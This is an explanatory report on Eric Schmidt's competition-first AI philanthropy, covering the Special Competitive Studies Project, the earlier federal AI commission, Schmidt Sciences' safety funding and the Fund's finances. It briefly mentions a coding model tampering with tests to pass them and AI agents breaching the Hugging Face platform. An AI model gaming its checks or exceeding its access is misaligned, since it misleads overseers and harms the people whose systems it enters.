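# The Special Competitive Studies Project and competition-first AI philanthropy

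## Eric Schmidt's AI giving and what "competition-first" means

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, pays for two kinds of work on artificial intelligence (AI). He funds the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that advises on how the United States can stay ahead of China in AI and related technologies. He also funds scientific research through Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit he and his wife Wendy founded in 2024, including work on how to keep AI systems from causing harm. This raises the questions of what each stream of money does and whether the two fit together or work against each other.

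Schmidt joined Google in 2001, ran the company until 2011 and then stayed on as executive chairman and technical adviser. According to his witness biography for the US House of Representatives, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advised the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020. He also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal advisory body, from 2018 to 2021. In SCSP's launch announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), Schmidt said he founded it because these two posts had convinced him that "the U.S. needs to think, organize and compete in significantly new ways."

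He also invests in companies that build AI. He owns about 1% of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026). He invested in 2021, when the company was worth $461 million; its latest valuation before that October 2026 report was $965 billion. It is unclear whether he has sold any of the stake since. His other AI holdings include Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. The same report put his fortune at $57.5 billion, while Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, put it at $66 billion two days later. Because of these holdings, he could gain from policies that favour American AI companies and from public confidence that AI is safe, so his financial interests bear on both kinds of giving.

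### Which organisation does what

SCSP and Schmidt Sciences have the same legal parent, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, describes the Fund as the family's private foundation and SCSP as its subsidiary, with Schmidt as chair and major funder. Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* also list the Fund as the organisation's parent.

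Under US law, a private foundation is a tax-exempt charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family, while a public charity typically raises money from many sources. Private foundations face strict limits on lobbying and on self-dealing (transactions between the foundation and its own donors or managers), and they must disclose their finances publicly each year on Form 990-PF. SCSP is a private foundation, an unusual form for a think tank that advises the government.

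SCSP publishes policy advice. In October 2026 its output included a preliminary report from a commission on robotics, a report on how America can win what SCSP calls the "AI diffusion race" (the contest over whose AI the rest of the world adopts), and a survey of American attitudes to AI with the pollster Gallup. It also runs a newsletter, several podcasts, an online course for national security staff, and the AI+ Expo, a large annual exhibition in Washington. Most of this is for people who make or influence government policy.

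Schmidt Sciences funds researchers in five fields: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and what it calls science systems. Its staff look for early-stage ideas with a high risk of failure, and researchers can apply only when it issues an open call. AI safety is one programme within the AI and advanced computing field, so "Schmidt's safety money" refers to a small part of a general science funder, not a separate organisation.

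Schmidt Futures is older than both. Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded it in 2017 as a philanthropic initiative to bet early on what his official biography calls "exceptional people". Its scientific work became the core of Schmidt Sciences, which said at its launch that it had evolved from five years of effort at Schmidt Futures. Older accounts of Schmidt's giving therefore credit Schmidt Futures with science programmes that now appear under Schmidt Sciences.

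The Schmidt Family Foundation, which the couple set up in 2008, can be confused with the Fund but is a separate body. According to Eric Schmidt's website, it makes grants and investments for renewable energy, food systems, ocean health and human rights. The couple also founded the Schmidt Ocean Institute, which gives scientists the use of a research ship and, like the foundation, is not part of the AI work.

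### Terms that recur in the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a written statement to a Senate forum in late 2023, Schmidt named GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini and Inflection's Pi as frontier models, which he described as large and very expensive to train. Newer systems have since overtaken all four. He thought cheaper "mid-tier" models, often free for anyone to download, were eighteen months to two years behind. That lag matters to policy because it roughly measures how long a dangerous ability stays in the hands of a few companies before it spreads.

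Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern model on examples and reward it for answers that score well, but the model can learn to earn the score in a way nobody wanted. A coding model rewarded for passing tests might learn to tamper with the tests. When his safety programme began in 2025, Schmidt said that advanced systems may "act in ways that contradict human values and interests". AI safety science includes alignment, but it also covers measuring what models can do, predicting failures and preventing deliberate misuse.

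Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. It comes up in arguments about national rivalry because of the claim that AI could rapidly improve itself. If so, a developer a few months ahead could extend its lead by using its systems to build better ones, and then using those to build better ones still. Schmidt presented a version of this scenario at the 2025 Expo. Goldman reported that he imagined a rival about six months behind that realises it will never catch up and then has to consider bombing its opponent's data centres. People who doubt that AI can improve itself so quickly have much less reason to treat a short lead as decisive.

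Export controls are government rules that stop companies from selling certain goods abroad without permission. The United States has used them to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, reasoning that a developer without enough of the best chips cannot train the best models. Schmidt favoured the policy and worked for it while he led the federal commission, but by May 2026 he was less confident in it. According to Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a machine-made transcript of his talk at that year's Expo, he said the controls had seemed to work but were "largely beginning to not work", because Chinese engineers had found ways to get more out of weaker chips with software. He put China within six months of the leading American models, where a year earlier he had said one to two years.

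### What makes giving competition-first

Competition-first philanthropy is giving whose main stated aim is for one country to lead in AI. The label is descriptive and implies no judgement about whether that aim is good. SCSP does not use the label for itself.

SCSP's description of itself fits the definition. Its *What We Do* page gives its mission as making recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness, and says it wants the country to be ready to "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030". *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a major topic, similarly introduces SCSP as a think tank "focused on securing a US-led technological future".

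The stated first aim of safety-first giving, by contrast, is to prevent AI from causing serious harm, whichever company or country builds it. For example, Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Investigating an American company's failures does not obviously help the United States lead in AI, so a funder whose first concern was that lead would have less reason to pay for it. The source of the money does not distinguish the two kinds of giving. Stan ties the next wave of safety funding to the stock market listings of AI companies, and the same listings may increase Schmidt's fortune.

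The definition relies on stated aims because outsiders can check them. Motives are harder to establish, and effects may take years to appear. But a mission statement is easy to write, and an organisation may drift from it or use it to hide other aims. The classification is therefore a starting point, and judging an organisation also requires evidence of what it funds and recommends.

Few funders have only one aim, so "competition-first" means that competition would take priority if a funder's aims conflicted. SCSP says that values are at the centre of the competition and that it wants to rally fellow democracies. On this view, an American lead is a means to a world in which democracies set the terms. SCSP still counts as competition-first because it sets out to secure that lead and frames its recommendations around it. If good evidence showed that a faster race made a catastrophic accident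 much more likely, a safety-first funder would have to stop supporting the race, while a competition-first funder could take the same evidence seriously and still look for the safety measures that would slow development least.

By the same definition, SCSP is competition-first, but Schmidt's giving as a whole is not. Schmidt Sciences describes its purpose as advancing science and technology "for positive global impact", with no mention of a national lead. One of its AI programmes, AI2050, asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial to society, and then work out which problems people must have solved.

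### Two hard cases

A defence-minded funder that wants the army to use AI to recognise targets might pay a university laboratory to find out why the software mistakes tractors for tanks in bad light. The resulting paper on reliability could look exactly like one that a safety funder had paid for, and the method might also help make civilian systems safer. The grant is still competition-first if its stated purpose is a military advantage, because the funder then needs reliability in order to deploy the system. Such a funder has good reason to study battlefield errors and much less reason to study whether a chatbot deceives its users. It may also want to keep the results from a rival, whereas a funder worried about accidents anywhere would normally want every developer to have them.

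Schmidt's own safety programme is close to this case because the donor is plainly defence-minded, but its stated purpose is different. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the programme aims to develop methods for testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so that they are less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused. The announcement does not mention a military purpose or an American lead, and the first researchers chosen included Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an institute in Quebec. On the stated-aim test this is safety giving. A sceptic could fairly reply that the donor's other interests might still affect which projects get money, and only the record of grants can show whether they do.

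The reverse case is a safety funder that argues for its own country's lead. Such a funder usually reasons that somebody will build very powerful AI, that some developers are more careful than others, and that a careful developer with a comfortable lead can slow down and test its systems before release. It may therefore support export controls for the sake of safety, and its advice in Washington could sound much like SCSP's. It remains safety-first as long as its support is conditional, meaning that it would have to change its position if the lead stopped giving developers time to be cautious or if the leading developers turned out to be careless.

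Schmidt's 2023 Senate statement shows how hard it can be to separate the two positions. He asked for $32 billion for non-defence AI research, chosen to match Cold War spending as a share of the economy, and argued that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade. He also warned that safety guardrails on AI models appear easy to remove, and proposed capability thresholds, so that if a model can do some specified dangerous thing, "then we should stop and consider how to handle this new capability." The statement is mainly competition-first, since most of its argument rests on American strength. But a threshold that made American developers stop would be a real concession to safety, and Schmidt did not explain what should happen if a rival kept going.

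His later remarks also point in both directions. At the 2026 Expo he complained that China's open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were largely uncontrolled and "not controlled in any way by us". A safety funder might make the first half of that complaint about any country's open models, while the second half is about American power. In October 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that the AI contest is not zero-sum and that China is not an enemy, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). China Daily is state-owned and may have selected his more conciliatory lines. Even if the report is complete, it covers Schmidt's own views, and SCSP's stated mission that month was still to see America win by 2030.

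## The federal commission that came first, 2018–2021

SCSP inherited its mission and team from NSCAI, the federal commission that Schmidt chaired. Congress created NSCAI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, one of the annual laws that set policy for the armed forces. The act became law on 13 August 2018, according to a case history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that later sued the commission for its records.

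Congress asked the commission how the United States could "advance the development of artificial intelligence" to meet its security and defence needs. In the *Preface* to its final report, NSCAI listed the nine subjects it had to cover: competitiveness, keeping a technological advantage, international cooperation and competition, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future evolution of AI. Two of the nine, military risks and ethics, deal directly with harm. Congress did not ask whether the country should speed up AI, so the competition-first outlook that SCSP inherited came from the law as well as from Schmidt.

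The commission had 15 members. The secretaries of defence and commerce appointed some, and the chairs and ranking members of six congressional committees appointed the rest. Members served for the life of the commission, which was due to close on 1 October 2020. Congress then extended it by a year, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and set a March 2021 deadline for its final report.

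### Who sat on it

EPIC's list of the members and their positions in December 2019 shows how many came from the technology industry.

| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Chair | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive and chairman of Google |
| Large technology companies | Safra Catz (chief executive, Oracle); Andy Jassy (chief executive, Amazon Web Services); Eric Horvitz (director, Microsoft Research Labs); Andrew Moore (head of Google Cloud AI) |
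| Investment firms | Chris Darby (chief executive, In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies); Gilman Louie (partner, Alsop Louie Partners) |
| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory); Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition); José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University); William Mark (SRI International); Jason Matheny (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) |
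| Former officials | Robert Work, vice chair (former deputy secretary of defence); Katharina McFarland (former assistant secretary of defence, then a consultant); Mignon Clyburn (former communications regulator, then a fellow at the Open Society Foundation) |

In *Playing Both Sides*, a critique for EPIC, Winters (2022) objected that companies such as Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts and stood to profit from the commission's advice. Schmidt also had AI investments while he was chair. The concern is reasonable, because one of the main proposals was a national research infrastructure built partly on cloud computing, and four commissioners worked for companies that sell cloud computing. But a conflict of interest does not show that the advice was wrong, and people who run large computing businesses know things about AI that retired officials would not.

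The commission also worked closely with the government it was advising. In his *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari, who ran the staff and later co-founded SCSP, thanked federal agencies for lending the commission civilian and military personnel, and wrote that members of Congress and their aides had worked closely with it too. This probably made the recommendations more practical, and it let some of the people who would have to act on them help prepare them.

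Before its final report, NSCAI gave advice in an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two further quarterly memorandums and several papers on the COVID-19 pandemic. The first interim report already argued that debates over ethics and human control should not "paralyze AI development", as Breaking Defense (2019) reported.

### What the final report said about America and China

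The commissioners approved the final report unanimously at a public online meeting and sent it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The 756-page report has 16 chapters in two parts, one on defending the country and the other on winning the technology competition. Most chapters have a separate "blueprint" with detailed steps for Congress and the agencies. The commission also drafted legislation and executive orders.

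Schmidt and Work gave the main finding in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commission argued that defenders need AI because attackers can use it to run cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and drone swarms faster than human operators can respond. In its view, the government had a few small programmes and some promising experiments but lacked the digital infrastructure and skilled staff to use AI widely. Schmidt and Work called the shortage of skilled staff the greatest obstacle.

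NSCAI's argument about competition centered on China. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* said that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China had the means and the ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. It also said that AI advances build on one another and give large advantages to whoever moves first.

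The commissioners were more measured about where China stood in 2021. Schmidt and Work described it as an AI "peer" in many areas and a leader in some applications, but the commission began its detailed plan for research funding by stating that the United States was still the world's leader. The commission also saw the contest as one of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression at home and increasingly abroad.

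The commissioners wrote that the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting off all trade in technology, as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post. Schmidt and Work said that countries should race together on projects such as finding vaccines, but that America "must win" the part of the competition that fed its strategic rivalry with China.

### The recommendations and the $32 billion

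The best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. In NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the blueprint for the chapter on research, the commission took the roughly $1 billion that the government spent in fiscal 2020 as its baseline and asked Congress to double the amount every year. Doubling every year from 2020 would reach $32 billion in 2025. The 2026 date works if the first doubling comes in fiscal 2022, the next budget Congress had to settle, with spending of $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion in successive years.

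A doubling schedule sets how fast funding grows, but it is not an estimate of how much research the field needs or could usefully absorb. In 2023, Schmidt asked the Senate for the same $32 billion and justified it by comparing it to Cold War spending.

Part of the money would go through a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, which would turn scientific ideas into working technology. The commission wanted the foundation's budget to reach $20 billion a year, spread across eight fields, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The plan also included 30 more national AI research institutes, at a total cost of $600 million, and five-year awards of about $5.5 million each for up to 100 leading researchers at a time.

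The commission wanted the Pentagon's AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). Added to the $32 billion, that makes the $40 billion for federal AI research that Schmidt and Work called a "modest down payment". They expected the wider cost, including digital infrastructure, to reach hundreds of billions.

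The commission also wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. This meant adopting common digital systems, training the workforce, speeding up purchasing and developing new ideas about how to fight. It also meant giving up older weapons unsuited to a war involving AI.

Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They suggested about $35 billion in federal investment and incentives to revive domestic manufacturing. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two chip generations ahead of China and to coordinate export controls with its allies on the equipment that makes advanced chips.

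To find more skilled people, the commission proposed a digital service academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve of outside experts and a digital corps for specialists already in government. It asked Congress to pay for thousands of fellowships and to make it easier for highly skilled immigrants to get visas and green cards and to change jobs. It also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, to coordinate the whole strategy.

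### How much safety it contained

NSCAI's final report has a full chapter on whether AI systems work as intended. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* explained that current systems were often brittle, meaning they could fail near the limits of what they handled well, and that those limits were hard to predict. The systems were also open to attack and could show unwanted bias. Tests designed for older technology could not settle these doubts, and agencies had no common way to measure whether an AI system was trustworthy. The commission concluded that the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing.

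The commission recommended more research on security and robustness, and regularly updated standards and measurement tools from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also recommended that each department critical to national security, and each branch of the armed services, appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI, a post that only the Defense Department had at the time. It wanted channels for staff to raise concerns, a review process for the most sensitive systems, and a way for people affected by an AI system to appeal.

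The commissioners justified this safety work mainly as a way to get AI adopted. If AI systems fail unpredictably, they wrote, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. This competition-first argument gives little reason to study dangers that would not deter buyers.

The blueprint on research funding shows a similar mix. Testing, robustness and risk assessment, three of its 11 priority areas, deal directly with safety. The testing item includes better ways to predict and control what an AI system does, so that several systems working together do not produce unexpected harm. That is close to what researchers now call AI safety science. The same list includes autonomous systems and progress "toward more general AI". It sets no amount for any of the 11 areas, so an agency could have followed the list and spent most of the money on making AI more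 capable.

The commission had also heard from people whose first concern was the danger of AI itself. In September 2020, three research and advocacy groups, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, jointly sent it their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020).

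### Autonomous weapons and talks with rivals

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing each step, were the most disputed subject. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argued that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorises their use. The commissioners thought such weapons might also save civilians, because AI might recognise targets more accurately. A study of the war in Afghanistan had found that misidentified targets were behind about half of the incidents in which American forces caused civilian casualties. The commissioners saw no need for a person to approve every step after approving a target or group of targets, but they wanted more frequent human checks in changeable places such as cities than at sea or in space.

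The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. States had not agreed on a definition of these weapons, and nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the software inside a rival's weapons, which no state was likely to allow. The commission also expected Russia and China to sign a treaty and then ignore it, leaving only law-abiding countries under its limits. The verification argument is the hardest to answer, since the same weapon might be autonomous or not depending on its code. The prediction about Russia and China is more speculative. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* explained a separate objection from people in the human rights and arms control community, who doubted that fully autonomous weapons could be trusted to follow the laws of war at all.

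In the chapter on weapons, the commissioners concluded that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons, but in the chapter on testing they wrote that traditional testing was not enough for AI. They said the procedures would have to adapt, and the weapons chapter refers readers to the testing chapter for the details. Their conclusion about weapons still depended on a kind of testing that the government had yet to develop.

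The commissioners also recognised that competition itself could be dangerous. They warned that countries might feel pressure to field untested systems quickly, or to choose designs that react so fast that people have little time to oversee them. AI-enabled weapons might also misread signals or interact in unexpected ways, turning a small clash into a larger one.

The commissioners proposed talking to rivals while competing with them. The United States would state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and would press Russia and China to say the same. Nobody could verify these promises, but the commissioners thought they could still help, because a country has less reason to automate its own forces if it believes its rivals have kept humans in charge. American officials would raise AI in their existing security dialogue with Russia and start a similar one with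 China. These talks might lead to an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea, or to automatic "tripwires" that keep a conflict from escalating unless a human decides it should.

The commission also wanted research on how to verify future arms control agreements, and on safeguards that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon. It was willing to share some of those safeguards with Russia and China, and cited a precedent from the 1970s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union technology that prevents the unauthorised arming of nuclear weapons. This was real safety work, but it dealt mainly with war between states, and it came with advice to speed up the military adoption of AI.

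### EPIC's lawsuit over records and meetings

The commission worked almost entirely in private for its first year, when it held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public. EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission that September. EPIC wanted all records prepared for or by the commission, advance notice of its meetings and the right to attend them. After receiving no records, EPIC sued the commission, Schmidt and the department on 27 September 2019.

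The case depended on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their papers available. The government argued at first that the commission was not an agency and so did not have to answer requests for records.

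Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument on 3 December 2019 because Congress had called the commission an establishment in the executive branch, and the records law covers such establishments. EPIC (2019) reported that he compared the government's invitation to read the law less literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child". The commission began releasing records the next month.

The government then argued that a body covered by the records law could not also be covered by the open-meetings law. It said, among other things, that the records law lets agencies withhold some internal deliberations, which would defeat the purpose of open advisory committees. In June 2020 the court answered that the open-meetings law already includes the records law's exemptions, so the two can work together.

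The government's other main argument was that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, whom the open-meetings law exempts. The court disagreed because the commissioners served on a temporary body, had other jobs and met as a full commission only every other month. It ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. But EPIC lost its claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, because the commission lacked the independent authority that law requires.

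Some of the released papers were embarrassing. One internal report described the consequences of China's use of AI as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for the technology. An outside presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants, and another framed American AI policy as direct competition with China. The records also revealed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure, which the government withheld in full. EPIC, a party to the case, chose these examples. Visitors' slides and staff documents show what the commissioners received, which may differ from what they believed. The papers are better evidence that the competitive framing was already present in the closed meetings, where outsiders could not challenge it.

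The commission said it had been "committed to transparency". In its preface it counted five public meetings with about 15 hours of discussion, more than 2,500 pages released in response to requests and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. It also described itself as a federal advisory committee, a status the government had disputed in court. The two rulings required much of this openness, although the commission may have done more than they required in some respects. The parties settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), and EPIC called the case a great success.

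EPIC was less happy with the final report. The group acknowledged that the commission had recommended mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and stronger privacy oversight, but had wanted binding limits on the use of AI. Winters later wrote that the commission had paid lip service to such values and made no specific recommendations to Congress to protect individuals. That criticism goes too far, given the safeguards EPIC itself had listed.

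### How much became law

The commission and its leaders described their success in Congress only in general terms. In March 2021 NSCAI wrote that Congress had already adopted "a number" of its recommendations in the defence act for fiscal 2021. In a tweet that September, which Winters reproduced, it said its work had inspired "hundreds of bills–some already law". The 2023 *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* to a Senate forum said that Congress had passed "many" of the commission's legislative recommendations. None of these statements says how many recommendations were enacted, and all come from people with an interest in showing that the work mattered. Marine Corps Times reported more cautiously that the government had adopted some of the early recommendations "either fully or partially".

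Even an exact count would need careful interpretation. Most bills never pass, so hundreds of bills show only that lawmakers were interested. A count would also give a new task force the same weight as a multibillion-dollar programme. The National AI Initiative Act, part of the fiscal 2021 defence act, set up a task force on a shared computing resource for researchers and authorised more spending on AI research, but Congress must pass a separate law to provide authorised funds. A match between a recommendation and a law also does not prove that one caused the other, because Congress may already have been moving in that direction. Laws that closely copied the commission's draft text would be better evidence of its influence.

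The commission's schedule called for $16 billion in federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put spending that year at roughly $3.3 billion. That was roughly triple the 2020 level but about a fifth of what the commission had planned. Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, though CSIS argued that companies underinvest in early-stage research and in subjects such as privacy and how AI systems reach their answers.

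In his 2023 statement, Bajraktari was also still asking Congress for the $32 billion, funding for the shared computing resource, and the Technology Competitiveness Council. Congress had already acted on chips by passing the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. The commission had argued for that kind of investment, but lawmakers also had a separate reason to act, because a chip shortage had been hurting American carmakers.

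NSCAI closed in October 2021, when its legal mandate expired. By then its team had moved to SCSP, and Schmidt was committing his own money to continue the work, as Miller reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (2021).

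## How SCSP is set up, funded and governed

NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021, and Schmidt announced SCSP, its private successor, four days later. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive, and Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, joined its board. Congress had asked the commission to study AI in security and defence, but SCSP chose a broader scope that included other emerging technologies and their effects on the economy and society.

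Many of the commission's managers took similar jobs at SCSP. According to SCSP's staff biographies, Michael Gable, the commission's chief of staff, became chief operating officer, and Michael Lueptow, its general counsel, became legal director. Tara Rigler, who had run the commission's communications, now runs SCSP's. Angela Ponmakha, who had made sure the commission complied with the open-meetings law, became SCSP's chief of staff.

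Neither the open-meetings law nor the Freedom of Information Act covers a private organisation that the government did not set up and does not control, so the openness that EPIC had won in court ended with the commission. SCSP can meet officials in private and refuse requests for its records. Winters called SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission, which fairly describes its people and subject. But SCSP lacks the commission's official standing. Congress had ordered the commission to report, and federal agencies had lent it staff.

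AI Today (2025), a magazine for SCSP's annual Expo, gives the organisation's own account of the change. The team had worked well together and saw a continuing need for its expertise. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who wrote a book about AI with Schmidt, suggested reviving a project he had led in the 1950s, this time to study AI and the threat from China. Schmidt agreed. The launch announcement did not mention China, so the magazine's account may reflect SCSP's later emphasis rather than its original one, or the founders may have preferred not to name China.

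### The Rockefeller precedent

Kissinger's model was the Special Studies Project, which ran from 1956 to 1960. Nelson Rockefeller, then president of his family's Rockefeller Brothers Fund, conceived it and hired Kissinger, then at Harvard, to direct it. Panels of prominent people from business, government and universities studied foreign policy, defence, the economy, education and American democracy.

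The project was most successful on defence. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the military panel rushed out its report ahead of the others and called for a large arms build-up. The New York Times put the report on its front page, and President Eisenhower took up many of its main recommendations in his State of the Union address in January 1958. The panel feared that the Soviet Union was gaining military superiority, but the "missile gap" that alarmed Americans in those years turned out to favour the United States. The precedent shows that a privately funded panel can change policy quickly, even while overestimating a rival.

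SCSP copied much of the earlier project's design, in which a wealthy family pays, former officials lend their authority, and panels divide up the work. SCSP has had six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology. Both projects also began out of concern about a rival power.

SCSP resembles Rockefeller's project less in other respects. Rockefeller's project finished after four years and published its collected reports as a book, while SCSP was still running in 2026, with permanent staff, courses and exhibitions. Rockefeller set out to clarify the country's "national purposes and objectives" and commissioned a panel on their moral framework, though the panel's report never appeared. SCSP started with its objective settled. Rockefeller also had to recruit his own team, whereas SCSP took over one that the government had assembled, along with the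 team's contacts in Congress and the Pentagon.

### A foundation within a foundation

SCSP calls itself a private foundation under the Schmidts' Fund for Strategic Innovation (tax number 46-3460261). But the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, reported in *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus* that it found no separate registration for SCSP in the public nonprofit databases of the IRS or the state of Virginia.

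SCSP is probably legally part of the Fund. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), the tax return for 2021, lists SCSP as one of the Fund's four largest charitable activities and Bajraktari as one of its officers. The Tech Transparency Project also reported that the Schmidts sit on SCSP's "board of managers", a term that limited liability companies commonly use. A foundation can legally own such a company outright and report the company's work on the foundation's return. Under this arrangement, outsiders cannot look up a separate return for SCSP.

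SCSP's parent organization may have changed since. A May 2026 directory entry, Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, named the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation as the parent. An operating foundation mainly runs its own projects instead of making grants, which would suit a think tank. But the entry cited no filing, and Goldman still named the Fund as the parent in June 2025.

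SCSP's place inside the Fund also means that money spent on it counts toward the minimum the Fund must distribute under tax law. A private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year for charitable purposes, and it can count the cost of running its own projects as well as its grants. For 2021 the Fund had to distribute $61.2 million and reported distributing $62.5 million. It did not need SCSP's spending to meet the minimum that year, because it had paid out $60.8 million more than required in the two previous years and could carry the excess forward.

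### What the law lets it tell Congress

US law imposes a penalty tax on private foundations that spend money to influence legislation. The tax starts at 20% of the amount spent and rises to 100% if the foundation does not correct the violation. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe tax too. A private foundation therefore cannot urge a senator to vote for a particular bill or ask the public to press for it, whereas a public charity may do a limited amount of both. Neither may support a candidate for office.

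The exceptions give a think tank considerable freedom. A private foundation may publish research that takes a position on a bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves and does not call on them to act. It may give technical advice to a congressional committee that asks for it in writing, and it may discuss broad problems, such as the country's technological strength, without promoting a specific bill.

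The restriction also covers only legislation, so a private foundation may ask an agency to change a regulation or a president to sign an executive order. This matters for SCSP because the executive branch decides much of American policy on export controls and military technology.

The Fund answered "No" on its 2021 return when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation. SCSP was less than three months old when that tax year ended, so the answer covers little of its work. By December 2025 SCSP had two senior directors of government affairs, Brandon Mckee and Jenilee Keefe Singer, who had both directed legislative affairs at the commission. They can legally brief congressional offices on SCSP's research. A conversation becomes lobbying if they refer to a specific bill and take a side on it, but outsiders usually cannot know whether they did.

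### Income, spending and grants

The public accounts cover the whole Fund, which also pays for scientific research and education. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars.

| Year | Income | Of which gifts received | Spending | Grants | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 412.2 | 359.5 | 78.3 | 36.3 | 1,716 |
| 2022 | 126.5 | 23.3 | 186.1 | 81.7 | 1,118 |
| 2023 | 357.9 | 233.7 | 374.7 | about 195 | 1,403 |
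| 2024 | 406.8 | 255.3 | 313.0 | 244.1 | 1,590 |

Most of these figures come from ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax returns. The grant totals after 2021 are less certain because they come from commercial databases. GrantExec's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* lists $81.7 million for 2023, but the total assets beside it match the 2022 return. Grantable's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* lists $244.1 million for 2024, up 24.9%, which implies about $195 million in 2023.

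The Fund's income varies with the size of the gifts it receives, and the Schmidts appear to supply nearly all of them. The 2021 return listed the couple as the managers who were major contributors and recorded no new substantial contributor that year. For 2022, Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* lists one grant from another nonprofit, worth $65,000. Gifts to the Fund are tax-deductible, so other taxpayers indirectly bear part of the cost of its work, including SCSP's.

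SCSP's spending is clear only for 2021, when the Fund reported spending $2,046,073 on it over roughly three months. That was under 3% of the Fund's total spending and about a fifth of what the Fund spent on Rise, a programme for talented teenagers. At that rate, SCSP would spend about $8 million a year, but this is a poor guide to its later budget because it has since added the Expo and other programmes. ProPublica's figures for 2022 to 2024 do not separate SCSP from the rest of the Fund, and Cause IQ lists SCSP as a programme in 2022 but gives no amount.

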